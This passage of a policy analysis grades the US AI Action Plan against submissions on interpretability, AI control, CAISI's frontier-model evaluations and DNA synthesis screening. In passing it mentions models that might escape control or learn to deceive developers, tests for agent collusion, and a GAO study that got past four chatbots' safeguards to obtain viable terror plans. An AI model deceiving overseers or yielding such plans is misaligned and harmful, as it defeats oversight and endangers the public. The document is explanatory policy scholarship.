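The White House did not ask the armed forces to wait for these breakthroughs, though a more cautious reader could accept the same reasoning and conclude that they should. Elsewhere in the Plan, it told the Department of Defense that whenever it successfully automates a priority workflow, it should try to make the change permanent "as quickly as practicable". That instruction doesn't depend on progress in interpretability. The research is meant to speed up adoption, but agencies are to adopt AI whether or not the research succeeds. The passage on interpretability research also doesn't mention that a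 system might escape human control, which many safety researchers would give as the first reason to do the research.

Three recommended actions follow.

The Plan recommends that DARPA launch a "technology development program" with CAISI and the National Science Foundation to advance interpretability, adversarial robustness and "AI control systems". The White House did not define "AI control systems". The term could mean the safeguards against untrusted models that safety researchers study, but engineers also use "control system" for ordinary steering mechanisms such as an autopilot. DARPA could follow the recommendation by funding either kind of work.

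The White House wanted the forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP was to write to guide federal spending on AI research, to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. But under the Action Plan's previous heading, it asked for the same strategy to prioritize research that "advance[s] the capabilities of AI". A strategy that prioritizes both will not help an agency choose between them when money is short.

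Under the Plan, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners are to coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative", in which people from American universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, security flaws and "use control", which probably means limits on who can use a system and for what. A hackathon can uncover flaws and interest students in the field, but it is too short for most of the research proposed in the submissions.

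None of the three has a budget or deadline, though "launch", the verb for DARPA's program, is among the firmer ones in the Plan.

### Comparing the requests with the text

The table applies the grades from the previous section to the main requests.

| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists: research led by DARPA, with NIST and the National Science Foundation | DARPA program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Adopted in substance |
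| Federation of American Scientists: multi-year funding from Congress | A heading that begins with "Invest", but no sum | Adopted with weaker force |
| Institute for Progress: defense-led challenge with prizes and promises to buy | The DARPA program, without prizes or promises to buy | Adopted with weaker force |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: priority in the national research strategy | Priority in the national research strategy | Adopted in substance |
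| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: research centers at national laboratories | None | Absent |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: a well-funded AI Safety Institute to lead on reliability | CAISI as DARPA's partner | Adopted with weaker force and for a different purpose |
| Bau and colleagues: a standard for outside access to models' internals | None | Absent |

The federation's proposal matches the Plan most closely in the agencies involved. It named DARPA, NIST and the National Science Foundation, and all three have a part in the Plan's program, with CAISI representing NIST. But this is weak evidence that the White House borrowed the design, because DARPA's earlier program and NSM-25 could have led officials to the same idea.

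The program's purpose is narrower than some respondents wanted. The federation wanted the research to serve hospitals and banks as well as the armed forces, and proposed studying which explanations different users find helpful. Americans for Responsible Innovation had in mind businesses that hesitate to rely on AI. A program designed for the military could still produce methods that work outside it, since a technique for finding a backdoor doesn't depend on who owns the model, but it might keep its best tools secret. The Plan omits the open tools, datasets and common tasks that the federation requested.

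The respondents' proposals were nearly as vague about deadlines as the White House's Plan. Only the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for timelines, as part of the research roadmaps it proposed, and the Plan contains no such roadmaps.

The biggest gap between the requests and the Plan is in funding, but nobody had proposed an amount, so no one can say how far the White House fell short. A figure would also have given Congress and the agencies something to accept or reject.

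The Plan also leaves the access problem mostly unsolved. In its section on open models, the White House acknowledged that academic research often relies on access to model weights, and it promised a supportive environment for developers who release them. But it said the choice between open and closed release is up to the developer. Researchers could therefore receive federal money to study frontier models and still be unable to examine the most capable ones. The research agreements in the federation's memo might have helped, but the Plan doesn't include them.

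Nor does the Plan make interpretability a factor in federal purchasing, as it does freedom from ideological bias.

### How much the passage is worth

Americans for Responsible Innovation was the most enthusiastic. Its policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, wrote in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that a call for "major investment" in this research was at the heart of the Plan. That is too generous, because the subject takes up one of the Plan's 30 headings and three of its more than 90 recommended actions, and the White House did not commit to an investment of any size.

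The passage is arguably still the safety organizations' largest gain in the Plan. In it, a White House that wanted to move faster on AI acknowledged that experts don't understand the most advanced systems, and told a capable agency, DARPA, to work on the problem. DARPA has its own budget and can start programs without a new law, so this recommendation was easier to carry out than one that depended on Congress. The motive may not matter much either, since a method that reveals what a model is computing would be valuable for safety even if the Pentagon paid for it in order to use more AI.

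That last argument has limits, because funders influence which problems researchers work on first. A defense agency has good reason to start with backdoors that a foreign enemy might plant. Safety researchers also worry that a model could learn to deceive its developers during ordinary training. Methods for finding planted backdoors may not work on learned deception, which may lack an author and a definite trigger.

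The Federation of American Scientists had asked for much of what the White House adopted, which gives its criticism some weight. Its *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* called the Plan's attention to interpretability "a promising step" but warned that the Plan as a whole would remain "aspirational" without funding, proper staffing and clear timelines. The group saw a contradiction between the Plan's ambitions and the administration's deep cuts to budgets and staff across the government, and it looked to Congress for the needed support.

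A 28 July 2025 post on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also criticized the Plan, listing interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the Plan overlooks. The Plan has a heading on interpretability, so the criticism is wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense as a complaint that the government should do more, because the post describes these gaps as areas that may need "more proactive federal involvement".

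The objection about money is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to the three actions. DARPA could pay for a first round of research by moving money from other projects. That would be harder for the National Science Foundation with its budget under pressure, and it is the partner that usually funds open university research. Cuts there could leave the program more military and less public than the Plan's wording suggests. The research strategy costs little to write, but it has an effect only if agencies follow it when they set their budgets. The hackathon is probably the cheapest and easiest to organize, so an administration that wanted to show quick progress could hold one without funding the longer research the safety organizations had asked for.

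## Government evaluation of frontier models

Interpretability research mostly needs funding, but evaluating frontier models also requires cooperation from the companies that build them. The government can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

In March 2025, respondents who valued the AI Safety Institute, the US office that did this testing, could not assume it would survive. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in November 2023, under the executive order that Trump had since revoked. No statute protected the institute, and its name included "safety", a goal that Trump's own order on AI left out.

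### What respondents wanted from government testing

Anthropic made four requests so that officials could "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic". It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with AI companies, including Anthropic. It wanted NIST to work with developers, intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security on a full set of national security evaluations and a protocol for applying them systematically. It also asked the government to give evaluators classified computing, in the cloud and on government premises, and to build a team that combined security knowledge with technical skill in AI.

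Classified computing matters because some tests involve secrets. For example, to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, an evaluator may have to compare it with information that can't go on an ordinary server.

Anthropic used DeepSeek R1 to show why speed mattered. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic didn't think R1 was capable enough to endanger national security, but it worried that a stronger and equally compliant model might appear on the open internet before the government had examined it. R1 is a competitor's product, but the argument applies equally to an American model that anyone can download.

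The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described in more detail who should do the testing. Its proposed center at NIST would improve measurement science, test models with their developers, write standards, and work with other countries' AI institutes. The National Security Agency would build classified cyber tests, and the National Nuclear Security Administration nuclear and radiological ones. The center would develop classified chemical and biological tests with the health and homeland security departments. Biden's memorandum NSM-25 had already divided the cyber and nuclear work in much the same way.

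The institute also wanted public, unclassified evaluations and tests for a wider range of behavior, including deception, secret cooperation between AI agents, and the ability to automate AI research. It asked NIST to help companies invite independent testers, under rules protecting good-faith researchers from liability. It wanted to keep the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI testing for national security.

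The Frontier Model Forum wanted the government involved mainly because officials know things about weapons that companies don't. It asked for voluntary testing and for testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. It also wanted closer work with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Forum praised NIST and the national laboratories but did not name the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Google backed its position as members.

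Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the AI Safety Institute to regularly assess how new models changed the risks, test foreign models such as R1, and send its findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. It also proposed that the administration require any federal contractor building state-of-the-art models to demonstrate strong safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. The administration could impose this requirement without a new law. Companies could avoid it by giving up their government business, though that would be expensive for some.

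The Forum and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted testing to be voluntary, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to require it of federal contractors. Anthropic accepted mandatory testing only if there was evidence of critical risks. None of these proposals would have let the government block a model's release.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But FedScoop judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the body's main role would stay "more or less the same".

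The list of duties mostly supports that judgment. A hearing charter, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), sets out the six tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI:

- act as industry's main government contact for AI testing and research;
- run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
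- lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems;
- work with other agencies on evaluation methods and assessments;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- help NIST write guidelines and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Biden had already made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing in NSM-25, and it kept that role, along with the agreements and technical guidance. The clearest change was greater attention to other countries. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that CAISI would look for backdoors and covert malicious behavior in adversaries' models, track how widely people used those models, and resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by foreign governments.

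The listed risks are also narrower than those in NSM-25, under which the institute was to examine whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own. Lutnick's examples cover hacking and weapons, and the reported concern about covert misbehavior applied to foreign systems. Because the list is introduced with "such as," CAISI is free to test an American model for deception, but none of the six tasks specifically directs it to.

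Lutnick renamed the institute seven weeks before the White House published the Plan. By then, the institute's supporters already knew that a successor would continue its work, and the officials drafting the Plan could assign tasks to the renamed office.

### Evaluation in the Plan

The White House dealt with evaluation under two headings in different pillars, and gave a different reason for it in each.

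"Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" appears in the Plan's section on innovation. It describes evaluations as a way to measure how reliably AI performs, especially in regulated industries, and says regulators should in time "explore" using them when applying existing law. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines so that federal agencies can test AI systems for their own purposes. NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies are to support the science of measurement. CAISI is also to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned, one of the few actions in the Plan with a schedule.

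Under the same heading, the Plan recommends investing in testbeds where researchers would test AI systems in realistic settings, such as farming, transportation and health care, and turn prototypes into products. It also recommends that the Commerce Department convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop shared metrics. Most of this would do more to help a hospital or an agency decide whether an AI tool works than to show whether a new frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

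In the Plan's section on diplomacy and security, the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". These risks include cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies with relevant expertise. It is also to check adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and assess how widely those systems are used in the American economy. Agencies are to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers, and CAISI is to keep its national security tests up to date.

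The White House justified testing American models partly as a way to learn about foreign models. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models are "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is a good reason to test, and it lets a company cooperate without appearing to submit to oversight. But testing for this purpose would be useful even if the government never acted on an American model, and the Plan doesn't say what should happen when an evaluation finds a serious danger. A company could also decline to take part, since a "partnership" imposes no duty on it.

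In the Plan's passage on free speech, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. The safety argument for testing does not depend on this work. The work gave CAISI a task that suited the administration's politics, but it also took up the time of a small staff.

Graded request by request, the proposals for a testing office did well, and those for broader or more public tests did badly.

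| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep the institute and build on its agreements | CAISI leads testing with developers | Adopted in substance |
| Anthropic: national security evaluations developed with companies | CAISI builds and updates such evaluations | Adopted in substance |
| Anthropic: a protocol for systematic testing | None | Absent |
| Anthropic: classified computing for evaluations | Secure data centers for military and intelligence work | Adopted for a different purpose |
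| Anthropic: a team of security and AI experts | Priority for hiring leading AI researchers | Adopted in substance |
| Frontier Model Forum: voluntary testing before and after release | Testing in partnership with developers | Adopted in substance |
| Frontier Model Forum: testbeds for national security tests | Testbeds for farming, transportation and health care | Adopted for a different purpose |
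| Frontier Model Forum: work with foreign testing institutes | None | Absent |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: a central office for evaluations and standards | CAISI | Adopted in substance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: tests for deception, collusion and automated AI research | None for American models | Absent |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: guidance and protection for independent testers | None | Absent |
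| Americans for Responsible Innovation: evaluation of foreign models | CAISI evaluates adversaries' systems | Adopted in substance |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | None | Absent |

The drafters could draw on the submissions, NSM-25, Lutnick's announcement, and the December 2024 report of a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat, which also recommended work on evaluations. In 2024, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a bill to authorize a center similar to CAISI.

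### Agreements, money and legal standing

The committee's research and technology subcommittee scheduled a hearing on the Plan for 14 January 2026, with OSTP director Michael Kratsios as the only witness. According to its charter, the hearing would cover what obstacles agencies might face in carrying out the Plan, how OSTP was coordinating the agencies, and how Congress could help. The committee wanted this information for a bill to renew the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which assigns AI research and standards work to several agencies. CAISI still depended on instructions from the Commerce Secretary, who could change them.

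Two months later, CAISI began work that resembles the Plan's recommendation on guidelines for agencies. It agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate tools on USAi, a platform where agencies try out generative AI. Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI would supply measurement frameworks, guidelines for assessing systems before deployment, and tools for checking their performance afterwards. In July, NIST announced its own evaluation platform. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Such data can make a test more trustworthy, because a model may do well on a public test simply by having seen the answers in training.

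CAISI also expanded its work with developers in May 2026, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let evaluators test models before and after release. The agreements also allow classified testing. They were renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships, and CAISI said they now reflected Lutnick's instructions and the Plan. Companies often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see whether a model can fulfil dangerous requests it would normally refuse.

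By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so testing had probably become routine. The announcement did not list the models or describe the results. Officials from other agencies were contributing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked the government to keep. The Plan doesn't mention the taskforce, but agencies can still carry out proposals that the White House left out.

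In March, CAISI also began a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could make companies that worry about their secrets more willing to accept voluntary testing.

CAISI did all this on a small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, and said the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

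The House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June 2026. The bill would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but its sponsors had not introduced it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do what it was already doing "a little bit better". A statute would probably matter more than the extra money, because it would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to close.

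### The model decisions of 2026 and the end of public reports

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

The government then imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that CAISI, the office responsible for evaluating models, was only marginally involved in these decisions. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, after presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders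 competed to influence it.

Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about these models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The documents may understate CAISI's work, because its findings could be classified or the companies could have left them out. Still, the difference suggests that the British institute was more useful to people outside government who wanted to know about the models.

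In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on leading models, according to anonymous sources cited in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

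Testers can publish their results without detailing how a model helped with an attack. There is a reasonable case for keeping those details secret, since they could guide an attacker. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, withheld such details when it published test results in November 2026. It had covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring, giving each model one of two attack scenarios. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported that investigators got past the safeguards of all four, and that outside experts judged the resulting plans workable. The office left out its prompts, the technical instructions and the names of the models behind each result.

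That study used only two models per scenario, and FedScoop described no comparison with people who had only a search engine. It is therefore better evidence that the safeguards failed than of how much the models added to an attacker's abilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also kept publishing its evaluations, including those of American models. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network that held sensitive research. Both models completed the attack on this network, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours with no human help. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the models' usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could break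 into a well-guarded company. The institute still considered the result a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September, Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order left the legal definition unchanged for the time being, so the new term covered the same technology.

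A change in the staff's reporting lines may matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in the center's work through an informal reporting arrangement. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or soften findings, while others hoped that the center would gain prominence and money. Closer ties to the president could help an office that had little say over Mythos and GPT-5.6. But Burns's removal shows that the White House could already intervene, and the arrangement gives the staff no protection if they report unwelcome findings.

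The center's purpose was also becoming less clear. In September, Trump had asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing played if companies could choose their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can test with classified information and does not depend on the company for income, though this independence benefits the public less if the results stay secret.

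### Whether the new name saved the institute's work

Much of the institute's work continued after its 2025 name change, which is the best evidence that the change helped. Companies kept handing over unreleased models, some of its technical experts stayed, and officials who disliked the word "safety" could present inherited agreements as their own policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had effectively proposed this trade in March 2025, when it offered to give up the old name in return for keeping the functions.

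There were other reasons to keep the office open, though. The largest developers wanted government experts to test their models, a House committee had already backed a similar center, and DeepSeek had given the administration a reason to want its own evaluators. These reasons might have kept the office open under its old name. Lutnick's public statement doesn't show whether he would have closed it without the name change, so its survival can't be attributed to the new name alone.

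The claim that the work narrowed has stronger support, but most of the narrowing came after 2025. Lutnick's list and the Plan put less emphasis on models that might act against their developers' wishes, although a voluntary agreement could still cover such tests. The halt to publication a year later was a clearer loss, and the new name and place in the Plan did not prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October that people should not have to rely entirely on trust in institutions when accepting AI's high-stakes outputs.

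The halt also weakened the reasoning behind Anthropic's original request for testing that would inform a decision on whether to make tests mandatory. CAISI's evaluations may have produced much of the evidence for that decision, but the public could no longer read its reports, and lawmakers considering a testing requirement were still asking why.

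## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Someone who learned from a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus would still need the material to make it. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies that produce it to order, and some of those companies screen their orders and customers. Biosecurity groups asked the White House to keep the federal rules for this screening and to test AI models.

### How screening works

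A customer sends a provider the sequence it wants as a string of letters, and the provider makes and ships the DNA or RNA. Before making it, a provider that screens uses software to compare the order with *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material. This second check matters because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

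In 2006, a Guardian journalist bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier, as Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby recalled in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's submission. The fragment could not have produced a working virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in suppliers' checks. Leading providers have since backed screening through their trade association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

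Each provider sees only its own orders, however, so if a customer divides a dangerous sequence among several companies, each company sees only a fragment. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Hopkins Center's commentary on the finished Plan, calls this "split ordering". Detecting it would require information from several competitors, whose customers may want to keep their work private.

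*Benchtop synthesizers* print DNA inside a laboratory, so no outside company handles each order. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but the machine also needs a built-in check on sequences.

AI made screening more pressing, partly because it could help more people do greater harm. Hopkins and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that available frontier models could not yet lead to high-consequence biological harm. They expected that to change quickly, with future models lowering the expertise needed to make a weapon and increasing the damage a designed pathogen could do.

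Second, AI can weaken the sequence check, because software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss a new design that works in a similar way. A study in Science in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the study came out. The episode is a good reason to update the software regularly rather than give up on screening.

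### The rules that Trump inherited

Screening in the United States began as voluntary good practice. The government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and between those years the industry developed its own standards from the guidance, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

Biden's Executive Order 14110 tied the guidance to federal research funding through OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* ("the Framework"), published on 29 April 2024. Agencies that fund life sciences research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that follow the Framework. Suppliers would *self-attest* (declare their own compliance). Because the duty fell on researchers, a supplier could ignore the Framework if it was willing to lose customers with federal grants.

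Grantees had until 26 April 2025 to comply, and stricter terms for benchtop machines and shorter sequences were to follow in 2026. Several agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture, had reportedly written the condition into their funding terms by the time Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It was unclear whether the condition still applied. The Johns Hopkins Center, which runs an information website on screening, was getting many questions about this from users and suspected that fewer suppliers were attesting.

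### What biosecurity groups asked for in March 2025

The Center was mostly trying to keep the existing Framework from lapsing by accident, so it asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" it. It proposed extending the April deadline by a couple of months, to give everyone time to learn that the policy was still in force, and asking suppliers and customers what guidance they needed.

In *Public Comment*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) submission, Carter and Teran asked the administration to "bolster" the Framework and commit to updating it every two years, since both biotechnology and AI were moving fast. They also wanted the United States to promote screening abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation included DNA screening among its national security requests.

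Both biosecurity groups also wanted the AI Safety Institute to test models for biological risks. The Center's experts had identified seven capabilities that worried them most, such as designing new virus subtypes that evade immunity, and the Center wanted the institute to start with those that could cause a mass-casualty event. Otherwise, it argued, developers would spend heavily on dozens of tests for lesser dangers. The Center presented this focus as a way to ease the burden on industry, and told OSTP that it also wanted to avoid "excessive regulations".

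Hopkins and colleagues also made a commercial case for screening, pointing out that American DNA companies that screen lead the market and that almost all the outside firms evaluating orders for them are American. This doesn't show that screening made the companies successful. They may well have succeeded first, since large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. NTI argued more convincingly that if other countries adopted screening, American providers would not have to compete with foreign ones that skip it.

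The Plan includes enforcement in place of self-attestation and a way for providers to share data about customers, neither of which the Center or NTI asked for in March.

### Executive Order 14292

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025, seven weeks after submissions closed and eleven weeks before the Plan came out. The order directed OSTP to produce an updated screening framework, which Hopkins expected on 1 August. It also renewed Biden's funding condition and called for a way to enforce it.

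Specialists have described the order's effect in nearly opposite ways. The Center's guide says it renews Biden's policy, while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says it "countermanded" the earlier requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. Both descriptions are partly right. Trump kept the principle that federal money should buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, but he ordered a rewrite of the document that explained how to do this. The health department's preparedness office posted a notice that agencies would "revise or replace" the Framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but the notice gave laboratory managers little guidance on what to do in the meantime.

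The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research that receives no federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed this and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner. The group wanted lawmakers to write the funding condition into law and provide clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines.

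### The Plan's three actions

Under the Plan's last heading, "Invest in Biosecurity", the White House wrote that AI could bring cures for new diseases but could also "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommended three actions.

The Plan's first measure is to require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and machines with "robust" sequence screening and customer verification. The government is to create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is among the firmest language in the Plan, and agencies could act on it without a new law because they already set the terms of their grants. The wording covers scientific research in general, whereas Biden's condition applied to funders of the life sciences. This may make little practical difference, since few researchers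 outside the life sciences order DNA.

The second action is for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to share data, so they can screen for "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". The White House did not mention divided orders, but Hopkins read the recommendation as an attempt to deal with them.

The Center's guide also proposes that NIST choose or accredit a third party to run a database. Providers would report suspicious orders to it, including possible fragments of a dangerous sequence, and the third party would look for connections among the reports. Providers would have no direct access, so they couldn't inspect what a customer had bought from a competitor. This arrangement would protect privacy better than a list circulated among companies, and would spare providers much of the analysis. Hopkins thought that Congress would probably have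 to pay for it.

The third action repeats word for word the Plan's earlier instruction to keep national security evaluations of AI up to date, so it gives CAISI no additional task. It doesn't mention biology, but its position under this heading implies that CAISI's work should cover biological risks.

The Center wanted CAISI to look beyond the general-purpose models that the Plan calls "frontier". Some models trained on biological data are much smaller but may have more worrying biological abilities. The Center's example is Evo 2, which took about 2.25×10²⁴ computing operations to train. That is far below the general reporting threshold in Biden's revoked order, but more than twenty times the order's separate threshold for biological models. The Plan has no such threshold for biological models, so CAISI would have to decide for itself which ones to test.

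The table grades the main requests against the Plan.

| Request | Nearest match in the Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center: keep the screening condition on federal research money | The same condition, with enforcement | Adopted in substance |
| Johns Hopkins Center: reaffirm the 2024 Framework and extend its deadline | None | Absent |
| Johns Hopkins Center: biological evaluations that put mass-casualty risks first | National security evaluations, with no order of priority | Adopted with weaker force |
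| NTI: strengthen the screening requirement | Enforcement in place of attestation | Adopted in substance |
| NTI: update the screening rules every two years | None | Absent |
| NTI: lead international efforts on screening | A statement that work with allies will be "essential", but no action | Adopted with weaker force |

On enforcement, the Plan is more demanding than the request, and the scale has no grade for that. The administration had criticized Biden's AI order as a burden on industry, yet it took one of the order's provisions and made it stricter. This was probably easier because the burden fell on universities and DNA suppliers rather than on AI developers.

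### What was new in July

The Center's guide calls the screening provision "one of our main recommendations for the AI Action Plan", and says much the same about CAISI's national security evaluations and the science of measuring AI models. This is a fair description of what the Center wanted but weak evidence of what it achieved, because on screening the White House was mostly repeating its own policy. As the guide itself notes, the funding condition goes back to Executive Order 14110, and Trump's May order included both the condition and its enforcement.

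The data-sharing mechanism seems to be the only new element in the biosecurity section. Hopkins does not trace it to any earlier order. The guide lists data sharing among the Center's main recommendations for updating the Framework, not for the Plan.

So if the Center or a similar group influenced this part of the Plan, it may have done so outside the March consultation. After Trump ordered a new framework in May, specialists had a more direct way to reach OSTP. Americans for Responsible Innovation sent its recommendations in July, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's comment, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), covered how to assess screening and the need to update standards. Officials working on the framework could have passed a specialist's idea to colleagues working on the Plan. They could also have thought of it themselves, because divided orders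 were a known weakness of the 2024 Framework.

Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer, for *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, that members of Congress from both parties had been "highly interested" in the subject even before the Plan came out.

### Who has to comply

The Plan would require recipients of federal research grants, such as universities, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal grants could still buy from any supplier, and a supplier that didn't want federally funded customers would have no duty to screen.

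The condition still has some effect on the rest of the market, because a supplier that serves both universities and private companies may find it simplest to screen every order. But someone planning misuse is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, and would look for a supplier outside the screening system. The condition therefore works best against misuse if nearly all suppliers have commercial reasons to join that system.

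In June 2026, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, helped write a strategy with the goal that more than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers by 2030. Another goal was for 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while DNA stayed cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). The two percentages measure different things, since a supplier can have a screening system that doesn't work well.

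### Fifteen months without a new framework

OSTP missed the August 2025 deadline. On 27 October, the Johns Hopkins Center's *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) asked it to release the updated framework. OSTP had been asking which federal regulations held back AI, a consultation that the Plan recommended under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Although the Center was requesting a regulation, it argued that uncertainty about the rules was also a barrier and that releasing the framework would speed up AI-powered biotechnology. The argument has some merit, because companies can't prepare to comply with a framework that doesn't exist yet.

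The White House first finished other work on biological research, issuing a policy on high-risk life sciences experiments in July 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting such experiments.

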